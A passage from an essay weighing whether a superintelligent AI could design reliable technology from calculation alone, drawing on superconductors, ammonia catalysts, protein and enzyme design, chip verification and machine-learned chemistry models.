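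The 151 K record, reported in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026), also owes more to experiment than to calculation. The researchers knew that squeezing this cuprate raises its critical temperature. They squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across, cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, hoping to preserve the increase. This worked, probably because of strain or defects in the crystal, though they have not settled the details. The increase is fragile, since warming one sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 K to 143 K. Another sample showed signs of superconductivity at 172 K, but they could not reproduce the result.

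In *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) used calculations for more than 20,000 metals to estimate how much better the predictable class could get. Combining the highest average frequency they found, about 1,800 K, with a strong coupling of λ = 2 would give about 260 K by the formula. But no metal in their data comes close to having both, because fast vibrations tend to affect electrons weakly, and the best materials trade one off against the other. They put the practical ceiling near the temperatures calculated for two hypothetical compounds, lithium silver hydride at 83 to 109 K and lithium gold hydride at 91 to 116 K, and judge room-temperature conventional superconductivity at ordinary pressure extremely unlikely.

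If that is right, even a perfect search of the predictable class would find nothing that superconducts at as high a temperature as a cuprate that chemists found by trial in 1993. But there are good reasons not to treat the ceiling as firm. Other theorists had recently estimated a limit of 300 to 600 K from fundamental constants. The data cover many metals, but not all of them. *Strain-Tunable High-Tc Superconductivity in Layered R3m B2CN* (2026) cites a newer prediction of more than 120 K for boron nitride with added hydrogen or lithium, which is slightly above the ceiling. Earlier physicists expected a maximum of 30 to 40 K. Magnesium diboride fits that limit at ordinary pressure, but the compressed hydrides reached several times that temperature.

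The calculations have also been much less reliable at predicting which materials can be made. Among compounds that should be nearly stable, Gao and colleagues found the highest predicted superconducting temperature, about 40 K, in lithium molybdenum nitride, but real samples contain defects that destroy the superconductivity. Compounds with higher predicted temperatures are increasingly unstable, and none of the best candidates has yet been made at ordinary pressure. Even for an ideal crystal of lithium silver hydride, the temperatures predicted by two advanced methods differ by 26 K.

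Magnesium diboride complicates the sceptic's case. Chemists had known the compound since the 1950s, and it belongs to a class that theory handles well, but until 2001 nobody noticed that it was the best conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure. A designer who could calculate the properties of every known compound would have found it decades earlier. Such searches are becoming easier, and Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) describes two superconductors found with machine learning.

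A high critical temperature is also a poor measure of practical value. Most hospital MRI scanners use niobium-titanium, which superconducts only below about 10 K but is easy to draw into wire. Cuprates are brittle, and almost forty years after their discovery they have not transformed the electricity grid. They support the claim that the best performance can be found where physical predictions are imprecise, but give much less support to the claim that decisive technology can be found there.

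### A catalyst found in a Swedish ore

The history of ammonia synthesis supports the sceptic's case more clearly. In the early 1900s, chemists could calculate how much ammonia they would get from nitrogen and hydrogen at any temperature and pressure, once they had measured the heat of the reaction and a few other quantities. They calculated that a good yield required high pressure and a fairly low temperature. At that temperature the reaction is far too slow without a catalyst, and they had no theory that predicted which catalyst would work.

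Fritz Haber made the process work in 1909 with osmium, a metal far too rare for industry. By 1912, Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF had run some 6,500 tests on about 2,500 substances to find a replacement. The best catalysts were based on iron. Pure iron had performed badly, but an ore from northern Sweden did much better because it contained impurities that nobody had known to add. Chemists took most of the century to work out in detail how the iron speeds up the reaction. Fertiliser made by the process now helps to feed nearly half the world's people, and the process depended on a catalyst that nobody could have designed.

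The search was fairly quick, though. Mittasch's team tried the Swedish ore within months of Haber's demonstration, and BASF opened a factory in 1913. The case is good evidence for the first part of premise 4, that large gains can lie in imprecise regimes, but weaker evidence that experiments there must be slow. Predictions in this regime have also become more precise. In 2001 Jens Nørskov and colleagues used DFT to calculate how strongly various metals bind nitrogen. Because molybdenum binds it too tightly and cobalt too loosely, they predicted that a combination would work well, and it did. By then they had ninety years of experiments on ammonia catalysts to learn from.

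### The predictions people forget

These cases are weak evidence of how often such predictions succeed, because anyone who picks them already knows how they turned out. Suppose people make 100 careful calculations about future inventions and 20 prove right. If 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures appear in history books, a reader will find 18 successes and four failures and conclude that such calculations are right about 80% of the time.

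Some of the missing failures were Tsiolkovsky's own. As a teenager he became convinced that centrifugal force could carry a machine into space, and he walked around Moscow all night in excitement before seeing his mistake at dawn. We know about this only because he later became famous for rockets. He also spent much of his time between 1885 and 1892 on the theory and design of an all-metal airship, a kind of craft that never became important. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. Physicists understood the nuclear reactions well, but hot plasma proved much harder to contain than early researchers had hoped, and two decades later there was still no working fusion power station.

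Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering but likewise concedes that the method's record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Lists of successes can also understate the record, because they leave out correct calculations that must have gone unnoticed when nobody paid to build the invention.

This problem is smaller for superconductivity because theorists publish predictions in bulk, so later researchers can count the misses. Theorists have predicted critical temperatures under high pressure quite accurately, but they have also listed many promising compounds for ordinary pressure that nobody has managed to make.

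Selection bias also affects the two sides of the argument differently. Premises 2 and 3 are general claims, so one clear counterexample seriously weakens them, however it was found. The rocket shows that well-known physics can contain a very large gain that nobody has exploited. But anyone who claims that an AI would probably find another such gain needs to know how often they occur, and that can't be estimated from a handful of famous inventions.

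## Protein design as a test of the argument

Protein designers usually publish how many designs they tested and how many failed, so their record is less affected by selection bias than a list of famous inventions. They also followed the advice behind conservative design. For decades they could not predict how an ordinary protein would fold, so they looked for unusual proteins whose folding they could predict. If premise 3 is right, they should have gained little by limiting themselves in this way.

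### Predicting a fold and choosing one

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things mostly use twenty kinds. In water the chain usually folds into one shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For example, a pocket of the right size can hold a molecule while chemical groups around it cause a reaction. *Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes* explains that under suitable conditions the sequence of amino acids alone determines the folded shape.

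The shape could still be hard to calculate. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Cyrus Levinthal first pointed out this problem. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* gives the usual answer, that the energies of the possible shapes form a funnel. Most moves towards the correct shape lower the chain's energy, so the chain reaches it without trying all the others.

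Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that designing a protein is easier than predicting the shape of a natural one. A designer can start with a shape and look for any sequence that will fold into it, while a scientist studying a natural protein has to work out the shape from a given sequence. Natural selection does not favour proteins that are more stable than they need to be, and random mutations seldom increase stability. Natural proteins therefore accumulate flaws until they are barely stable enough, which makes their shapes hard to predict. A designer can choose amino acids that all favour the same shape, for instance by putting oily ones on the inside and opposite charges where two parts should attract each other.

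Drexler also pointed out that a chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 that did. As with the five-subsystem machine, knowing that these sequences exist does not identify them. But Drexler wrote that engineers need to produce useful systems "in a reasonable number of attempts", so he was assuming here that they could test what they made, not defending one-shot design.

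### Design came first

This view was unusual at the time. In *Protein engineering*, a survey by dozens of specialists, Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) recall that a critic in the 1980s called the field a "pipe-dream", and that a commentary in the first issue of its journal in 1986 treated complete design as an aspiration. By 1988 Drexler could point to a success, a four-helix protein called alpha-4. Its folded shape was 22 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, compared with 4 to 9 kcal/mol for typical natural proteins of similar size.

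Later measurements showed that the inside of alpha-4 was more fluid than that of a natural protein, so some designers do not count it as a success. They count Top7, from 2003, as the first. Drexler's prediction therefore took either seven or twenty-two years to come true, depending on how closely the protein has to match the plan. But he was right that designing proteins would come before predicting the shapes of natural ones. Nobody could accurately predict the shapes of most natural proteins until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did in 2020.

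Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues designed a protein called Top7 (*Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, 2003). They began with a sketch of a fold that did not appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and assembled 172 rough backbones from short pieces of known proteins. No sequence fitted these backbones well, so their program alternated between choosing the best sequence for the shape and adjusting the shape to suit the sequence. The finished protein had 93 amino acids and no significant similarity to any natural sequence. Its measured backbone differed from the design by about 1.2 ångströms (Å), slightly less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. At the time, the best predictions for natural proteins of that size were off by more than 4 Å.

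Top7 also had a large safety margin, as its folded shape was 13.2 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain. If an unforeseen flaw had reduced that margin by 5 kcal/mol, only about one molecule in a million would have been unfolded at any moment. The same flaw would unfold most copies of a natural protein with a margin of 4 kcal/mol. So the designers could tolerate errors in their energy calculations that would have ruined a prediction about a natural protein.

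Nine years later, in *Principles for designing ideal protein structures*, Koga, Tatsumi-Koga and colleagues (2012) set out rules for achieving this kind of success. They ran folding simulations on backbones with no particular sequence and compared the results with known proteins. One rule concerns hairpins, in which a loop joins two neighbouring strands. A loop of two or three amino acids nearly always gives the hairpin one handedness, while a loop of five usually gives it the other. Two more rules describe how a helix packs against a strand beside it. Because the rules hold almost regardless of which amino acids are used, designers can exclude many wrong shapes before choosing a sequence.

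The researchers then designed proteins for five folds. They simulated the folding of each candidate at least 200,000 times and kept roughly the best tenth for testing. Of the 54 they made, 45 dissolved in water and 25 were stable at 95°C, but only 11 passed every test, including one for clumping. The success rate was between 8% and 40%, depending on the fold. Even with good design rules and very thorough simulations, most of the designs failed, though the researchers needed only about five attempts for each success.

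### From tens of thousands of tests to thirty

Most of these early proteins had no function. Sticking to another protein is one of the simplest useful things a protein can do. Designers call proteins that do this binders, and they can, for example, block a signal that causes a disease. Before deep learning, usually fewer than 1% of designed binders worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01% did, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Teams made up for this by testing 10,000 to 100,000 designs per campaign.

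AlphaFold2 changed this, at first by helping designers filter their designs. They gave it the sequence of a new binder and discarded the design if the predicted shape did not match the intended one. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) tested about 80,000 designs against four targets and found that such filters raised the success rate nearly tenfold. AlphaFold2 worked on these artificial proteins even though some people had doubted it would. For natural proteins it also uses related sequences from other species, and a new protein has no relatives. But designed proteins are more regular than natural ones, which seems to make them easier to predict, as Drexler's argument would suggest.

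Designers now also use neural networks to generate proteins. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, works like an image generator, starting with randomly placed points and removing noise step by step until they form a plausible backbone. Another program then chooses the sequence. BindCraft in effect runs AlphaFold2 backwards. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes how BindCraft starts with a random sequence, predicts how that sequence would sit against the target, and calculates which changes would make AlphaFold2 more confident that the two fit together.

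Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, report that between 10% and 100% of BindCraft's designs worked, depending on the target. "One-shot" means that the designs needed no later improvement by experiment, which is less demanding than working the first time. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10% to 64% for small protein binders, from 30 to 100 designs per target. *BoltzGen*, another generator from 2025, found binders for four of five targets with 20 designs each. These figures come from the tools' developers, who mostly chose the targets. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, outside users applied BindCraft to short peptides, which it was not built for, and got binders for a well-known cancer protein but none for an important immune target.

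The best recent data come from *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), in which two Anthropic models made the design decisions. The models received a 16,000-word protocol, a budget for cloud computing and the names of 16 target proteins. They chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran public design tools, and returned 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. One target clumped and gave no usable result. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15, 354 bound (27%), and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. In a recent open competition for one of the targets, 9 of 245 designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 for the same target. Nobody measured the structures, so some of the binders may attach somewhere other than where Claude intended.

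The results look weaker as a test of one-shot design. Claude's top-ranked design for a target bound 49% of the time. A device that needed five such proteins, with one attempt at each, would work about 3% of the time if the attempts were independent. Testing dozens of candidates for each protein would raise the chance to about 71%, since 14 of 15 targets had a binder.

The failures also tended to cluster. Only one target had no successful binders, and Claude had made at least 30 designs for it. If each design had had an independent 27% chance of binding, the chance of all 30 failing would have been about 1 in 13,000. The failures very probably had a common cause, in either the target or the tools Claude used.

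### Stable proteins that did little

Binding requires two surfaces to fit, but an enzyme also has to speed up a reaction, which requires a much finer fit. Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, note that moving the reactive groups by a few tenths of an ångström can slow an enzyme by orders of magnitude. The model of Top7 was off by 1.2 Å on average, which was easily accurate enough to give the right fold but much too inaccurate to design a good enzyme.

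The search for predictability made this problem worse. Natural proteins contain kinked helices, bulging strands, strained loops and buried polar groups. Koga and colleagues attribute these irregularities partly to evolution for function, and they wrote their rules to produce proteins without them. But an enzyme may need such irregularities to hold its reactive groups in place. Listov and colleagues measured the conflict in one of their own enzymes. When they replaced the amino acid that carries out the reaction with an inert one, the protein lost all its activity, and its melting temperature rose from about 85°C to above 100°C.

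Their test case was the Kemp elimination, in which a base pulls a proton off a small ring-shaped molecule and the ring opens. Designers like this reaction because no known natural enzyme evolved to perform it. They measure success by catalytic efficiency, written k_cat/K_M. Here k_cat is the number of reactions each enzyme molecule can carry out per second when it has plenty of starting material, and K_M is the concentration at which it works at half that speed. When the starting material is scarce, the rate per enzyme molecule is roughly

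rate = (k_cat/K_M) × concentration.

At a substrate concentration of one micromolar, an enzyme with an efficiency of 100 M⁻¹ s⁻¹ carries out one reaction in about three hours. An enzyme with an efficiency of 100,000 M⁻¹ s⁻¹, the median for natural enzymes, takes ten seconds.

The first computed Kemp enzymes were in the slow group. *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* reports that only eight of 59 designs showed any activity. The best started at 163 M⁻¹ s⁻¹ and reached about 600,000 after stabilising changes and 16 rounds of directed evolution, in which researchers make many random variants, test them, keep the best and repeat. A later design, HG3, rose from 430 to 230,000 in 17 rounds. According to *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design*, the evolved version resembled the ideal arrangement the designers had aimed for but had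 not found by calculation.

This result most favours the sceptic. Designers who kept to what they could predict made very stable proteins that did almost nothing, and most of the useful activity came from trial and error.

### The enzymes of 2025

Two research groups have since designed much better enzymes without random mutation. One worked on serine hydrolases, a family that includes several digestive enzymes. These enzymes use water to break a chemical bond in four steps, so the same group of atoms has to suit each step in turn. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko, Pellock and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt in which the proteins' measured structures closely matched the design. The proteins still could not complete the reaction, because the designers had left out something that mattered.

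They suspected that the reactive groups moved around too much during some of the steps, so they trained a neural network to predict how those groups would be positioned at each step and used it to reject designs made with RFdiffusion. In their first two rounds they tested 321 designs, of which 12 started the reaction but stalled after about one cycle. In the third round, two of 132 designs could repeat the reaction, with efficiencies of 22 and 410. Further redesign raised the highest efficiency to 3,800, after almost 600 tests in all. They wrote that their enzymes were still orders of magnitude slower than natural hydrolases. The version published in 2025 reported better results. Listov and colleagues put the efficiencies of this and similar work at 10,000 to 100,000, but say the enzymes achieved this by binding the starting material tightly. The enzymes still carried out less than one reaction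 per second.

Listov and colleagues took a different approach to the Kemp elimination. They built thousands of backbones by recombining pieces of one family of natural enzymes, stabilised them by calculation, and placed the reactive groups inside. Of the 73 designs they tested, three showed activity. The better two had efficiencies of 130 and 210, no improvement on earlier work. They then recalculated the surroundings of the active sites in those two and tested 18 new versions. The best reached 12,700, and changing one amino acid then raised this to 123,000.

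| Enzyme | Method | Efficiency (M⁻¹ s⁻¹) | Reactions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG3 (Kemp) | Calculation | 430 | 0.68 |
| HG3 after evolution | 17 rounds of mutation and testing | 230,000 | 700 |
| Best serine hydrolase, 2024 | Calculation, several rounds of tests | 3,800 | 0.02 or less |
| Kemp enzyme, 2025 | Calculation, two rounds of tests | 12,700 | 2.8 |
| The same, one more change | Calculation, three rounds of tests | 123,000 | 30 |
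| Median natural enzyme | Evolution | 100,000 | 10 |

The comparison with natural enzymes makes the Kemp designs look somewhat better than they are, because natural enzymes often carry out harder reactions. *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots* calls the Kemp elimination "easy" in principle, since it needs only a base to remove one proton, although high speeds are difficult to reach. The designers also used a framework that evolution had shaped for catalysis, though the best design differed from its nearest natural relative by more than 140 mutations.

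The last change to the Kemp enzyme replaced a flat, ring-shaped amino acid next to the starting material. Every earlier computational design had placed one there because designers thought it was needed for binding, and Listov and colleagues had required one too. When they tried replacing it, their program calculated about the same energy for two replacements as for the original. One made little difference to the enzyme, and the other, leucine, made it ten times as efficient. A tenfold change in rate corresponds to only about 1.4 kcal/mol, roughly the size of error that chemists struggle to get below. So the program could identify leucine as a candidate, but the researchers had to test it to find out that it was better.

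The belief in the ring was a common-cause error that had lasted almost two decades. It was mild because it made the enzymes slower, but they still worked. It is also some evidence against premise 2, since anyone could have tried leucine years earlier.

### What widened the predictable range

Protein design between 2003 and 2012 fits premise 3 well but premise 2 badly. Neither nature nor human engineers had used most of the enormous number of predictable folds, but those that designers made were of little practical use. By 2026 people could, with a modest number of tests, design many binders and also enzymes for at least one easy reaction. Premise 3 can therefore be true of a field and become less true as the field's models improve. Ai and colleagues think protein engineering may be entering a "golden age", though they still list designing function among its major challenges.

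People disagree about what this implies for AI. In 2023 a commenter told titotal that AlphaFold had basically refuted the pessimism about band gaps, since protein folding had also looked hopelessly complicated. titotal replied that AlphaFold showed only that the limit on accuracy for that particular problem was further away than people had thought. This seems right, but it also means that experts can be badly wrong about where their field's limits are.

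The sceptic can answer that proteins became predictable largely because people measured so many of them. AlphaFold2 was trained on roughly 170,000 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and older methods relied on the same archive. An early version of the program behind Top7 produced proteins with partly molten cores, which Kuhlman and colleagues fixed in part by resetting the sizes of its atoms to match distances in measured structures. Berkeley Lab (2024) credits much of the understanding of protein energies behind Top7 to high-resolution structures. Even Claude's ranking method had been checked against 3,532 earlier designs; only 391 had bound, but the failures also showed which scores could be trusted.

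However, existing data were sometimes enough. Listov and colleagues conclude that physics-based methods were already reliable enough to design efficient enzymes in natural folds, without large new data sets or AI-generated backbones. Several of their main tools dated from 2018 or earlier. A better designer might have made a similar enzyme years sooner from data already public at the time.

An AI would also have the archive, so for proteins much of the slow experimental work is already done. The sceptic's point is stronger in fields without such an archive, including molecular nanotechnology. Proteins are an unusually favourable case, because laboratories can order the DNA for a new one and have cells make it, and because thousands of researchers spent fifty years recording their measurements in a common format.

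Better models have so far reduced the number of experiments without eliminating them. For binders, the number of designs in a typical campaign fell from tens of thousands to tens. For the Kemp elimination, fewer than a hundred tests led to an enzyme about half as efficient as the one that took 17 rounds of evolution. The evolved enzyme can still carry out 23 times as many reactions per second as the new one, compared with about a thousand times as many as the original computed design.

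## Making unpredictable things predictable

Protein designers greatly widened the range of molecules they could predict in about twenty years, so the laws of physics had not set their earlier limit. A defender can answer the sceptical argument by claiming that the boundary of every reliably modelable regime can move in this way, and that premise 2 therefore describes only what humans can predict today. Engineers can move the boundary by arranging imprecise parts so that the whole machine behaves predictably, or by modelling the parts better.

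### Signals that lose their errors

Computer chips work reliably although no two of their transistors are identical and electrical noise disturbs every signal. Suppose a circuit uses 0 volts for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1, and a signal that should be 1 volt arrives at 0.9. The logic gate that receives it produces the same new signal, close to 0 or 1 volt, for any input well above half a volt, so the missing tenth of a volt has no further effect. Every gate corrects its input in this way, which engineers call restoration.

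In an analogue circuit, each stage passes its error on to the next. If 100 amplifiers in a row each make a signal 1% too strong, the last one delivers 2.7 times the intended strength. In a digital circuit, an error matters only if it is large enough to flip a bit within a single stage. If a gate tolerates errors of 0.3 volts and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, a bit flips about once in a billion operations. With half the noise, this would practically never happen. So the designer has to know that the noise is small, but does not have to predict what any particular transistor will do.

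Drexler's mechanical computer would get the same benefit, because a rod slightly out of place still either blocks its neighbour or lets it pass. Living cells similarly use chemistry to correct errors. The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000 letters, then cut out most of their mistakes. But restoration needs a physical difference between a right state and a wrong one, and a designer can't always arrange that. For example, a carbon atom bonded in the wrong place may be as stable as one in the right place.

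### Spare copies and feedback

Engineers also build several copies of a part. Suppose a part gives a wrong answer with probability p = 0.01, and a machine runs three copies and takes the majority's answer. The machine is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Five copies reduce it to about 0.001%. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that people could build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts in roughly this way, provided each part was right often enough.

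The figures depend on the copies failing independently. If a tenth of the errors come from a cause that affects every copy at once, three copies are wrong about 0.12% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 0.1%.

An AI that is unsure of its designs would do better to include different versions of each part than copies of one version, since copies of a bad design all fail. In an earlier example, a machine needed a thousand different parts, each with a 99% chance of working, and had almost no chance of working itself. If it carries three independent versions of each part and needs only one of the three to work, the machine's chance of working rises to 99.9%. The same approach would close the gap in Drexler's five-subsystem argument, because the designer would not need to know in advance which options work. A machine that carried all ten options for each subsystem, and could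 switch to one that worked, would succeed 99.5% of the time. The machine would in effect test the options itself, which could be much faster than building one prototype after another.

Carrying ten pumps adds weight and takes up space, and a broken pump must not damage the others. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If there is a 0.1% chance, for each of the thousand kinds of part, that all its versions rely on the same false assumption, the machine's chance of working falls to about 37%, however many versions it carries.

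Feedback can correct errors that nobody foresaw. A thermostat keeps a house warm whether the cold comes from the weather or an open window, because it responds to the temperature and needs no model of the cause. In the simplest kind of feedback, the correction is K times the remaining error, and a disturbance that would have shifted the output by d shifts it by only

d / (1 + K).

With K = 99, a fault that would have cooled a furnace by 50 degrees cools it by half a degree. The experimenters at CBN used a crude form of feedback. They moved a molecule closer to the silicon in tiny steps until it reacted, so they didn't have to predict the exact distance.

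A designer who relies on feedback needs an accurate sensor instead of an accurate model. A thermostat that reads two degrees too high keeps the house two degrees too cold. The correction also has to arrive in time. If a shower takes ten seconds to respond, someone adjusting it tends to make the water too hot, then too cold. An unstable F-1 rocket engine burned through in milliseconds, leaving little time for a correction.

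### Chips that fail although the physics is certain

Chip designers have used all these methods for decades, and their first attempts still usually need correcting. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), run with the Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first version they manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens says the figure was 24% in its 2022 survey and about 30% in surveys over the preceding two decades.

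The long decline is hard to interpret. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants working on such chips, an especially large share of whom design processors and AI accelerators. It also reports that the organisers changed how they recruited people in 2024, so the last two surveys are comparable with each other but less so with older ones. Needing a second version also doesn't necessarily make a chip's first version useless, since it may work well enough for engineers to test most of the chip's software.

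Mistakes in the logic have been the leading cause of these repeat attempts. The transistors behave as the physics predicts, but the designers have connected them in a way that gives the wrong result. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a chip can fail when its blocks interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and its software runs in emulation. A chip with 100 blocks has 4,950 pairs of blocks. If one pair in 1,650 contains a serious mistake, chips have three such mistakes on average, and about 5% have none. Nobody can check every state, because just 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states.

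So for human teams, reliable physics is far from enough for getting a design right the first time. The survey is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because finding logical mistakes takes thought more than experiments, and AI systems already produce long machine-checked proofs. A proof can cover every state of a chip without listing them all. But it shows only that the design meets its specification, and some of the failures that Verification Academy describes come from assumptions that nobody stated until the chip was being tested in the lab.

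### When an AI can predict what humans cannot

Suppose an AI can accurately predict how some class of materials behaves and human engineers cannot. Humans will have learned to use those materials only by trial and error, so they will probably have missed many good designs. The AI can design with them confidently, so premise 2 is false for that class. This is the most direct answer to the claim that a designer who stays within predictable physics gives up the advantage, because physics the AI can predict reliably may still be unpredictable to everyone else.

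Researchers have started to use machine learning to build better models of this kind. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang et al., 2025) describes Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that supplies the part of DFT physicists usually approximate by hand. It starts from simple properties of the electrons at each point around a molecule and learns how conditions at one point affect the energy at another. Hybrids, the most accurate common alternatives, take three to six times as long as Skala for this part of the calculation.

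On a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical tests, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best hybrid tested. When it predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol on 183 molecules of a kind that its training covered, which is within the usual standard of chemical accuracy. Adding 17 molecules of a kind it wasn't trained on raises the average to 1.23, which implies an average error of about 4.6 on those 17.

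The researchers calculated most of the roughly 400,000 energy differences in the training data, rather than measuring them in a laboratory, using slow, highly accurate methods that earlier chemists had checked against experiments. This is the most important detail for the argument about AI, because an AI with enough computing power could do the same. leplen accepted in 2013 that checking fast approximations against a slow exact calculation would weaken the sceptical case if it were practical, and it is now practical for small molecules.

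### Outside the training data

A sceptic can object that a radically new design is likely to fall outside the model's training data. Coveney and Highfield (2026) write in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* that an AI's reliability "collapses" on inputs unlike its training data, though Skala's record on such inputs is mixed.

In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) applied the network unchanged to crystals, although it had been trained only on molecules and atoms. For 13 forms of ice, its average error in the energy holding the crystal together was about 0.3 kcal/mol per molecule. In *Beyond the Ground State*, Trushin and Kühne (2026) tested it on molecules that had absorbed energy, a case its training had not targeted. The table compares some of these results with the best conventional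 form of DFT in the same test.

| Prediction | Did the training cover this kind? | Skala's average error | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 sets of chemical tests (weighted) | Mostly | 2.80 kcal/mol | 3.23 kcal/mol |
| 76 reaction barriers | Yes | 1.75 kcal/mol | 1.22 kcal/mol |
| Band gaps of 15 crystals | No | 0.43 eV | 0.40 eV |
| Energy to excite 12 small molecules | No | 0.17 eV | 0.41 eV |
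| Difference between two excited states | No | 0.18 eV | 0.09 eV |

Whether Skala was trained on a kind of problem is a poor guide to whether it outperforms other methods. Of the results that matter to a builder of molecular machines, its weakest is on reaction barriers, which it was trained on. An error of 1.75 kcal/mol there makes a predicted reaction rate wrong by a factor of about twenty at room temperature. Good averages can also hide large errors. Skala's energy for one kind of excitation in ethylene, one of the simplest organic molecules, was 0.7 eV (about 16 kcal/mol) too low.

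Its errors on crystals tended to go the same way. Pototschnig and colleagues calculated the spacing of atoms in ten simple solids, and all ten results were too small. In their most complete calculation, the spacing in diamond was 0.7% too small and the stiffness was 8% too high. These errors would hardly matter for Drexler's machine parts, which tolerate much larger errors in stiffness, but the spacing error could matter when growing one crystal on top of another, where a mismatch of 1% or 2% can cause defects.

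Other learned models also seem to get worse gradually beyond their training data. *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems* (2026) describes a model trained on crystals with up to nine atoms in the repeating unit. Its error per atom was about 60% larger on crystals with 10 to 24 atoms in the unit.

The sceptic's point is strongest where accurate data are hard to calculate. Luise and colleagues say that Skala's training data contain only minimal information about transition metals, and that producing enough accurate data for strongly interacting electrons will require scientific and computational advances. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) adds that such data are also scarce for large solids, and that it is unclear which model to use where molecules meet metals. Many industrial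 catalysts, including the iron used to make ammonia, work at such surfaces. A superintelligence might find the missing algorithm, but today's results give little direct evidence that it would.

### Knowing when to distrust the model

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are trained on quantum calculations to predict energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, leaving out the electrons. This makes much larger simulations practical. On Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of how well models identify stable crystals, the leader in November 2026 scored 0.935 out of 1, according to *ILMlip* (2026). One of that paper's own models predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 K.

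A model can do well on such a ranking and still fail at a related task. *EquiformerV3* (2026) reports that an earlier version identified stable crystals well but predicted thermal conductivity badly, with an error of 1.68 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. The new version cut this to 0.28, and the best model of late 2026 has an error of 0.08. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) attributes a similar weakness in its own model to the training. Heat flow depends on subtle changes in the forces as atoms move away from their resting places, and the training had not directly targeted those changes. So researchers can repair a weakness quickly once they know about it, but they found this one by comparing the model with reference calculations.

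The forum sceptic who runs a nanotechnology company accepted that learned models were improving, and mentioned one that had learned from crystals and did well on liquids and gases, but worried about how anyone could know the models' accuracy where there is nothing to compare them with. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) also lists how to judge a model's quality as an unsolved problem. The problem is especially serious for a designer who searches hard, because the search will favour designs that the model overrates.

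*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) reports that most general-purpose potentials give no warning when a simulation moves beyond their training data. A common remedy is to train several copies and distrust their predictions when they differ, but copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Lysogorskiy and colleagues instead use a warning score that measures how far each atom's surroundings are from the training examples. The score's correlation with the size of the actual error was 0.50 on data similar to the training set and 0.62 on data less like it, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Three separately trained copies did better, at 0.69 and 0.80, but took three times the computation. Both methods give useful warnings, but neither is good enough to certify a design.

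A designer can also discard doubtful cases. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, compared several models on each structure and rejected the structure if no model seemed reliable. They kept 77% of the structures, and the chosen prediction was within their tolerance for 93% of those. This is conservative design applied to the model itself, and someone with millions of candidate materials loses little by rejecting a quarter of them. But if a machine depended on ten such predictions with independent errors, the chance that all ten were within tolerance would be about 47%. The tolerance, 0.1 eV per atom, was also fairly loose, and they judged the predictions against a more accurate form of DFT rather than experiments.

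### Crystals that may not have been new

Predictions about materials can also be accurate as calculations and still not describe what synthesis produces. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently, which is good evidence that many of the predictions were realistic. But critics found some of the crystals "fantastical or unworkable", as Coveney and Highfield put it.

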